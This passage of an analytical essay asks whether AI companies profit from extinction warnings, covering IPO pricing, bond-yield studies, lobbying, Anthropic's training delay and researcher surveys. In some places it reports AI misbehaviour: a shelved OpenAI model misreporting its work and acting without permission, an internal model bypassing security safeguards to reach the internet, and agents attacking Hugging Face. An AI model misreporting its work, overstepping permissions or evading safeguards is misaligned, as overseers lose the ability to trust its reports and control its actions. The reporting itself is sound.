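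Anthropic also told investors it might not always put their profits first. On the opening page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company explains that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios had suggested in June that this could make some investors value the shares less.

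Demand was strong all the same. Anthropic (2026) had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but offered 980 million at $83, for a total of $81 billion, the largest IPO on record. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price, while the Nasdaq index fell 2.3 per cent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026).

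The risk of extinction did not deter these buyers, but nobody knows what they would have paid for the same company if its executives had never mentioned it. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reports that some investors were nervous about tougher regulation and growing public hostility to AI. Extinction warnings may well contribute to both, so they could have lowered a price that was high for other reasons.

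### Bond yields after model releases

An investor who believed the warnings could still have bought shares in AI companies. Extinction would make shares, bonds and cash equally worthless, so expecting it gives no reason to prefer one to another. The choice depends on how each would do if humanity survived. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* quotes a similar remark from 2015, when Altman predicted that AI would probably destroy the world but that there would be "great companies" before then.

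Fear of extinction should, however, affect interest rates. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, work out how in *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025). People who doubt that they will be alive in thirty years have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. People who expect to be much richer in thirty years also have less reason to save. Leaving aside uncertainty about growth, the relationship in their model is roughly:

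long-term interest rate ≈ impatience + δ + γg

Here *g* is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly probability of an event after which investments no longer matter. If δ rises from 0 to 1 per cent, interest rates should rise by about one percentage point. Such an event could be extinction or an abundance so great that nobody needs money. Andrews and Farboodi call these "doom" and "bliss", and show that investors' beliefs about either would have the same effect on prices.

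They listed 18 major model releases in 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. For the 15 releases with enough data before and after, they measured how yields on US Treasury bonds, the interest rates investors earn by lending to the government, changed between 15 trading days before each release and 15 trading days after. To see how often chance would produce changes as large, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates.

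Yields fell by an average of more than 12 basis points, or 0.12 percentage points. In a revised version of the paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi report medians instead, and most of these fell by more than 10 basis points. Random dates produced a change that large only about 4 per cent of the time for 30-year bonds, but 15 per cent of the time for ten-year bonds, so chance can't be ruled out for the ten-year bonds.

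Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors took seriously the possibility of AI transforming the economy, but that the releases made them expect slower growth, a lower chance of doom or bliss, or both. If only the yearly probability of doom or bliss (δ) changed, the average release lowered it by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 3 points over all 15. That would require the probability to have started at 3 per cent or more, or to have risen between releases. Bond traders in early 2023 probably did not think doom or bliss that likely, so lower expectations of growth probably explain at least part of the fall in bond yields.

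The evidence for this finding is also weaker than it looks. The effect was smaller in 2024 than in 2023. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, although leaving out any single date barely changed the results. Yields moved down more consistently than usual around the releases, but the moves were no larger than usual. Andrews and Farboodi accept that something other than AI may have caused the effect.

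The paper covers releases of AI models, not warnings about them, which is the bigger limitation for the interest claim. It also looks at bonds instead of shares in AI companies, and investors could expect slow growth across the economy while expecting those companies to do very well. Greater fear of extinction would, by itself, have raised yields, so the paper offers no sign that new models frightened bondholders. It does not show whether a warning helps a company raise money.

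### The Citrini essay

Gloomy forecasts about AI can lower share prices. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published an essay about a hypothetical future in which companies rush to replace workers with AI tools that soon become cheap and interchangeable. Shares in several companies it mentioned, including DoorDash, American Express, Uber and Mastercard, fell by 4 per cent or more, according to Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk*. IBM's shares fell by 13 per cent that week, but Axios attributes this to an Anthropic announcement about old computer code.

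Citrini's essay was about jobs and business models, so readers who found it convincing could sell shares in the companies most at risk and buy others. Investors can't respond to an extinction warning in the same way, because extinction would make every company's shares worthless. The episode therefore can't show how investors would react to an extinction warning they believed, though it does show that they don't ignore every alarming story about AI.

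A critic might reply that the essay was good publicity for AI, since it assumed that AI could do the work of all those people. Shares fell mostly at companies that AI might harm, not at those that sell it. But in Citrini's scenario, companies that sell AI suffer too, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper tool.

Kedrosky told Axios that investors pay attention to independent writers because banks want to handle the AI companies' share sales, so their analysts keep quiet about any doubts. If he is right, bank analysts' public statements are a poor guide to what investors think. This affects the September testimony less, since Sarma and Singh do not work for banks.

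### How to measure the effect of a warning

Economists could test the interest claim with an *event study*, the method Andrews and Farboodi applied to bonds. They would compare how a company's shares moved after a warning with how they would normally have moved. Suppose a share usually moves by 1.5 per cent when the market moves by 1 per cent. If the market falls by 2 per cent on the day of the warning, the share should fall by about 3 per cent. If the share falls by only 1 per cent, its *abnormal return* is 2 per cent, and the warning is one possible explanation.

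A single warning would rarely be enough to show an effect. If the share's abnormal return typically varies by 3 percentage points from day to day, a gain of 2 is unremarkable. Researchers would need about 18 separate warnings to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of that size. The warnings would also have to come when there was little other AI news, which rules out the two most famous ones.

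The 2023 statement came out six days after Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, forecast sales far above analysts' expectations. Nvidia's shares rose by about a quarter the next day, and investors were still buying AI shares when the statement appeared. Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, the day OpenAI published its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. If AI shares rose that week, investors may have been responding to the proof.

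OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares on either date, so researchers would have to use the shares of Nvidia, Microsoft or Alphabet, which earn much of their money in other ways. Anthropic's listing removes this difficulty for future warnings, but its shares have little trading history so far.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, and called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The rise is weak evidence for a critic who argues that talking about danger raises share prices, because the shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to establish how much they normally move. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic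 had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed. Amodei also gave shareholders some reassurance in his essay, where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Even on a day with little other news, a rise in share prices after a warning would be hard to interpret. People are more likely to warn when AI has just improved, and the improvement could raise prices by itself. A warning may also have no effect because investors have heard it before. Amodei has already put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, so repeating the figure might not move prices, even if they moved a great deal the first time.

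Researchers could reduce these problems by comparing executives' warnings with their boasts and with outsiders' warnings, as in the proposed experiment on buying and investing. When an executive warns about AI, investors may infer that the company has something impressive it has not released. They have less reason to infer this from a warning by Geoffrey Hinton. The critics would have good evidence that executives profit from talk of extinction if an executive's warnings raised the company's share price more than similar boasts did, and Hinton's warnings did not raise it.

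Share prices would still not show why private investors funded these companies before they listed. Investment funds often write internal memos to justify large purchases. If a fund gave the danger of AI as a reason to pay more, its memo would directly support the interest claim. A memo in which the fund dismissed the danger in a sentence would show only that the danger had not deterred it from investing.

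## What AI companies have lobbied for and what they have given up

Legislators hear extinction warnings too, and a company could profit if they respond with rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. One of his examples was American states' limits on truck weights, which helped the railways.

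Critics who apply the idea to AI describe four steps:

1. Company leaders warn that advanced AI could kill everyone.
2. Alarmed legislators forbid anyone to build it without a licence, which requires safety tests, audits and tight security.
3. Large companies can afford this and small ones can't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licence costs $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend all of it.
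4. Rivals give up, and the companies that warned gain more from the lack of competition than they spend on the licence.

The third step depends on who needs a licence. If the law exempts start-ups, it mostly burdens the large companies. It could still hurt companies that publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), because nobody can recall a published model or control who uses it.

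Someone who believed the warnings would probably want licensing too, so a call for it does not confirm the theory. It would be better evidence if a company kept pressing for binding rules after legislators had drafted them, and wanted those rules to burden others more than itself. The theory would not fit a company that fought binding rules, or accepted ones that burdened it more than its rivals.

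### Who makes the accusation

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an early version of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), borrowing the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists wanted to ban the sale of alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers welcomed the ban because they profited from illegal sales. Andreessen thinks many who warn about AI are sincere Baptists, but casts chief executives who want regulation as bootleggers hoping for a government-protected cartel. On this account, regulatory capture could succeed even if most of the people giving the warnings were sincere.

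That October, the computer scientist Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying". Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

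All four had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, Ng runs a fund that creates them, and Sacks came to the White House from venture capital. Meta published the weights of its main models, so strict licensing could have hurt it more than OpenAI or Anthropic. These interests are a reason to check the accusation against what the companies did, much of which is on the public record.

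### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Developers would have to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet, and let independent experts audit them. Altman added that the rules should not slow small start-ups or open-source projects below the threshold. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI.

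OpenAI had been asking for something different in Europe. According to TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), which relied on European Commission documents, the company sent European officials a white paper about the draft AI Act in September 2022. Some legislators wanted to treat all general-purpose AI systems as "high risk", a category with strict requirements for documentation and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself but could be used in high-risk ways. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and gave their developers fewer duties.

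A week after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European law but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. He withdrew the threat within days.

These positions can be reconciled if OpenAI thought that GPT-3 was harmless but that some later model would not be. It would then make sense to want light rules for the first and a licence for the second. But this was also very convenient for OpenAI, which was welcoming rules that did not exist while resisting ones that were about to apply to its products.

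The European lobbying is nevertheless a poor example of regulatory capture. OpenAI, with Microsoft's money behind it, could have met heavy duties on every general-purpose model more easily than a European start-up could. If it had been trying to shut out small rivals, it should have welcomed those duties. Instead it asked for lighter rules, as companies in most industries do, and these would have helped its small rivals too.

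OpenAI also stopped campaigning for licences. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws and offer developers a voluntary partnership with the federal government. In the same submission, it asked for help with infrastructure and for the freedom to train models on copyrighted material. It justified these requests by the need to stay ahead of China. In May, Altman told another Senate committee that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous".

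Altman may have changed his mind, or adapted to a government that disliked regulation. Or perhaps the 2023 proposal was only ever meant to make a good impression. In each case, OpenAI was no longer trying to build the barrier that, according to the capture theory, it wanted.

Luccioni and LaCroix make a broader version of the charge, which fits this record better. They argue that company leaders warn about their own technology while demanding huge amounts of capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental oversight to build it faster than rivals in China. OpenAI did ask for several such favours. But fear of losing to China was enough to justify them, and the belief that AI might kill everyone is an obvious reason not to build it faster.

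### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which gave the companies a specific bill to support or oppose. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. The bill was the first serious attempt in the United States to turn warnings about catastrophic risk into binding law, though it would not have required developers to get a licence.

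| Company | Had its leaders signed the 2023 statement? | Position on SB 1047 | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Opposed | The federal government should regulate frontier models, and a state law would drive away talent |
| Google | Yes, at Google DeepMind | Opposed | The bill would make California a worse place to develop AI |
| Meta | No | Opposed | Developers could be liable for what other people did with published models |
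| Anthropic | Yes | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | After the amendments, the benefits probably outweighed the costs |

The bill exempted almost every start-up, since few could spend $100 million on training one model. It would have been especially awkward for Meta, a competitor that gave its models away. OpenAI and Google therefore had a reasonable opportunity to support rules that would hurt rivals more than themselves, but they opposed the bill alongside Meta. Whether a company's leaders had warned of extinction did not reliably predict its position, and all three companies had an obvious commercial reason to avoid new legal duties.

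Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to California's leaders that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was now opposing it. Wiener complained that OpenAI's letter did not criticise any particular provision of the bill. This evidence damages Altman's credibility, but it shows OpenAI warning about AI and then resisting regulation, which is nearly the opposite of regulatory capture.

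Anthropic's record is mixed. In July 2024 it asked legislators to remove two parts of Wiener's bill: a proposed state agency and the attorney general's power to sue over unsafe practices before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain. The company had weakened the bill and then given it lukewarm support, when support from a leading developer was valuable to Wiener.

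Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company, xAI, would have had to comply with it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting it, many of them against their employer's position. Those employees were very unlikely to be trying to protect their companies from competition. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

California's 2025 frontier AI law is a better example for the critics. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. The law's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it did not shut out start-ups. But Anthropic was already publishing the kind of safety plan the law required, and the law forced its larger competitors to do the same, so the company might have endorsed it even without fearing a catastrophe.

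### Money for elections

Companies and investors have spent far more on opposing state AI laws than on supporting them. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political action committee that wants a single national policy and opposes what it considers a patchwork of state rules. It raised $125 million that year. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored a law on catastrophic risks from AI. By February 2026 Meta had set aside another $65 million, mainly for state elections.

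Anthropic announced in the same month that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group opposes federal attempts to override state laws without replacing them with strong national rules. All these figures date from well before the November 2026 elections, so the final totals are probably higher.

The committee's money came partly from Andreessen, who thinks the extinction warnings are nonsense, and partly from the president of a company whose chief executive had signed one. Both donors wanted fewer state rules. Anthropic's donation fits the capture theory better, because the company both issues warnings and spends money to get regulation. Whether it is trying to capture the regulators depends on which rules it wants and who would have to follow them.

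### What Amodei asked for in 2026

Amodei set out most of those rules in two essays. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), appeared in September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In it, Amodei says that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build better AI. He also cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet.

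Amodei proposed three steps and committed Anthropic to the first regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third step would bring in authoritarian governments as far as possible.

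The second step deserves the most suspicion. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If the leading companies slow down together, each can spend less on the race while keeping its place in it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei wrote the essay. The company was also boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

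A sincere company would also prefer to slow down together with its rivals. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gave an example. Suppose a company believes that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. If someone will build it quickly anyway, the company would make disaster more likely by stopping alone. The reasoning is valid, but most companies can persuade themselves that their rivals are less careful, and can then use it to justify carrying on until everyone else agrees to stop.

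The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is more specific. It proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. According to Ortutay, Amodei wants "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, and wants the law to block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

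These are the binding rules that the capture theory predicts, and small developers could find some of them expensive. But two of Amodei's other positions don't fit the theory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one federal rulebook and protection from lawsuits for anyone who followed it, which would be worth a great deal to a company as large as Anthropic.

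The proposed speed limit would also be hardest on the leading company. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a competitor could use most of the waiting period to catch up.

Amodei's proposals on trade look more like self-interest. In the essay, he supports three bills to tighten controls on chips, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to compete with Anthropic. The bills would also reduce American chipmakers' sales but cost Anthropic little. This is the clearest case of Anthropic seeking rules that burden others more than itself. However, someone who feared both catastrophe and a Chinese lead would support the same bills.

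### The model OpenAI shelved

Companies can back up their warnings with a *costly signal*, an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked the belief. A chief executive who holds back a profitable product might be giving up a lot, whereas merely saying that AI is dangerous requires no sacrifice. The sacrifice has to be large, with no other good reason to make it.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was less honest about what it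 had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI could easily have made the same decision without believing that AI might cause extinction, just as carmakers delay cars with faulty brakes. Businesses pay for AI agents, and an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions is a bad product. It might delete a customer's files and report that everything had gone well. After a summer of stories about rogue agents, another incident would also have been embarrassing and possibly expensive.

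OpenAI's loss was real but limited. It told the Journal that it would concentrate on making future models safer, and that it expected them to be even more capable. It released one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, so it went without a better product for a matter of weeks. This is some evidence that its safety tests can stop a release, which matters to customers, but very little evidence about what its leaders believe will happen to humanity.

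OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that such delays hurt them competitively. Delaying training postpones every product that would have come from the model, so it may have hurt OpenAI more than shelving Astra did. But any company whose model had just bypassed its safeguards would have reason to stop and fix them.

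Altman and Brockman published an essay on the same day as Amodei's second, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. By then, Brockman had been helping to fund a campaign against state AI laws for more than a year. The two positions are compatible if Brockman thinks only a national government should set such limits. Still, he spent much less on the essay than on the campaign.

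### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a response to a faulty product, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and according to Nolan it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

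Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. When a model advances the frontier, the company will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wants companies to pause their research as soon as possible, estimates that the delay will make little difference to safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because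 Anthropic has delayed one training run but continued the rest of its research, so its staff can keep looking for better methods.

The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research. The group estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. It estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants the law to require would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates come from one group's uncertain model of future events.

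The estimate of two to three days measures how much the delay helps everyone else, but whether the delay is a costly signal depends on how much it hurts Anthropic. If Anthropic's next model reaches customers six weeks late, the company could lose a lot of money, even though dangerous capabilities arrive only days later. But if its research hardly slows down, its competitors may gain very little.

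Outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic is losing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would have moved its time and computing power to the later stages of training anyway. Only people who know Anthropic's earlier schedule can answer that. The outside evaluators that Amodei promised in September might be able to, if Anthropic shows them the plans and lets them publish what they find. A false account would be risky for the company, since many employees would know it was false and one might tell the press.

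Anthropic's transfer of staff looks like a bigger sacrifice than the delay. According to Nolan, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely, mainly from teams that build its models, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Experienced AI researchers are scarce, and these people will no longer be making the next model more capable. Some of the work would make commercial sense anyway, though, because any company would want to stop a competitor from stealing its weights, and customers want models that follow instructions.

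If Anthropic were acting cynically, it would have had other reasons to make an announcement like this. Days before the company's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the first day of trading. Caution also helps Anthropic recruit. Amodei writes that many of its employees joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Slowing down is also easier for a company that is ahead of its competitors.

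Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its stock market debut, which doesn't suggest that it was trying to sell shares. If it had expected talk of danger to excite investors, it could have made the announcement before the sale. But it may equally have waited because it feared that a delay would put investors off, so the timing doesn't show that its leaders are sincere.

Amodei thinks that careful companies can make the risks "very small", and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A six-week delay, more safety staff and no general halt are about what one would expect from someone who holds that view, though they would make little sense for someone who expected the next model to kill everyone. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. On that view,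 Anthropic is doing far too little, but it could still be sincere and mistaken.

Amodei also says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, finds that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when it had no choice. They may be equally unable to tell whether the latest delay was voluntary.

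### Costs that others imposed

Governments and courts have also imposed burdens on AI companies. These are relevant to whether warning is good for business, but they are not evidence about sincerity because the companies did not choose them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now licenses AI models in practice, although the president's executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

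The second step of the capture argument had therefore more or less happened, and its first effect was to cost a leading company 19 days of sales of its best products. It is not clear that Anthropic's warnings had anything to do with the order, but a company that tells governments its products may be catastrophically dangerous should expect that one of them might believe it. Critics could reply that a licensing system may eventually protect large companies even if it inconveniences them at first. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford lawyers and lobbyists to deal with the Commerce Department, while a start-up might give up. Researchers could test this by comparing how long the government takes to clear models from large and small developers.

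A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 is more directly connected to the warnings. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Their argument is a version of the interest claim, that the companies were using talk of danger as cover for competing less.

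Price-fixing is usually secret, so the openness of the proposals suggests that they were not an attempt to hide a cartel. But Amodei had also asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Someone who believed the warnings would need legal permission to talk to competitors about slowing down, but someone who wanted a cartel would also want it. Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for an exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

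A company that slows down when its rivals don't can show that it is not just waiting for them. Anthropic may have to decide in January whether to do that. If its security and alignment still fall short of its own standard, and a competitor has released a better model, Anthropic would lose customers and possibly its lead by delaying longer. A company that did not believe its own warnings would have little reason to accept those losses.

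## What surveys of AI researchers show

Critics would have a better reason to discount the extinction warnings if the only people who believed them were those who profit from AI. The companies' conduct is weak evidence of what their executives believe, because sincere and cynical executives often act alike. Anonymous surveys of researchers are more useful, because anonymous answers can't impress investors and many of the respondents work at universities.

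### The newest surveys

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked researchers what rate of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity. Slower progress was chosen by 35 per cent and faster progress by 39 per cent. Researchers may well have become more worried since then, but the 2023 question did not offer stopping as an option. People can also want a slowdown for reasons other than extinction, such as fraud or lost jobs.

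*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. The survey used the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. Assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10 per cent of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people or designing weapons.

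These figures are not estimates of extinction, because a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The 272-member panel also included people who were not AI researchers, and its members read each other's reasons, so their final answers are not independent. But the panel ranked false information among the five most severe risks, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, so thinking about catastrophe had not made these experts forget about present harms.

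AI Impacts' 2023 survey, now three years old, is still the best source on the probability of extinction itself. The group ran another survey in 2024, but as of October 2025 it had not released the results and said they would come "soon".

### The AI Impacts survey

Yoshua Bengio relies on the 2023 survey when he argues that the risk is too large to ignore. For that survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Their emails reached about 18,500 people, and 2,778 of them, or 15 per cent, took part that October for $50 each.

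Every participant had to imagine that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then assigned probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five possible long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each participant answered a more direct question, chosen at random from a set of three.

| What researchers estimated the probability of | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
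|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers, which barely affect the median. Kestin and Soares note that the mean was 9 per cent for an extremely bad outcome and 16.2 per cent for extinction or disempowerment at any time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4 per cent when the second question is limited to 100 years. A campaigner who quotes 16 per cent and a sceptic who quotes 5 per cent can therefore both be reporting the same answers correctly.

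In the last row of the table, the median probability that AI destroys humanity because people cannot control it is twice the median for AI destroying humanity for any reason, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Most of this difference comes from respondents' preference for round numbers. When slightly fewer than half of them say 10 per cent or more, the median is 5, and when slightly more than half do, it jumps to 10. The shares were 47 per cent for the broader event and 51 per cent for the narrower one, and with samples of this size a gap of four points could easily be chance.

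The word "disempowerment" causes a bigger problem. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some participants wrote in other disasters. A participant might have been thinking of a permanent dictatorship that kept everyone alive. The expected toll of 400 million deaths based on Bengio's figure is too high if much of the 5 per cent is for outcomes that people would survive.

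Critics of extinction warnings could make more use of this survey. In it, 55 per cent of respondents said people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. That supports the part of the inflation claim about what the public believes. Researchers also rated eleven worrying scenarios. False information ranked first, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe ranked seventh, just below biased AI making injustice worse.

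Grace and colleagues found that 68 per cent of participants thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5 per cent. The typical researcher in 2023 seems to have thought that AI would probably go well, with some chance of disaster, and that the public was frightened partly for the wrong reasons.

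### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to explain why experts differ so much in their *P(doom)*, the probability they assign to AI causing extinction or a comparable disaster. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a conference AI Impacts also used, and 111 responded. Most of the safety researchers among them came through a Cambridge fellowship programme that also paid for the survey.

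Participants said how far they agreed with nine statements, and some answers tended to go together. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own often thought that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. People who saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself were more likely to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. These are only tendencies. Overall, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

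Field also asked participants how well they knew some terms from safety research, including *scalable oversight*, which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew a fair amount about it, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of those who knew less. Only 23 per cent of participants were in the better-informed group, so the 15 per cent who agreed were probably three or four people.

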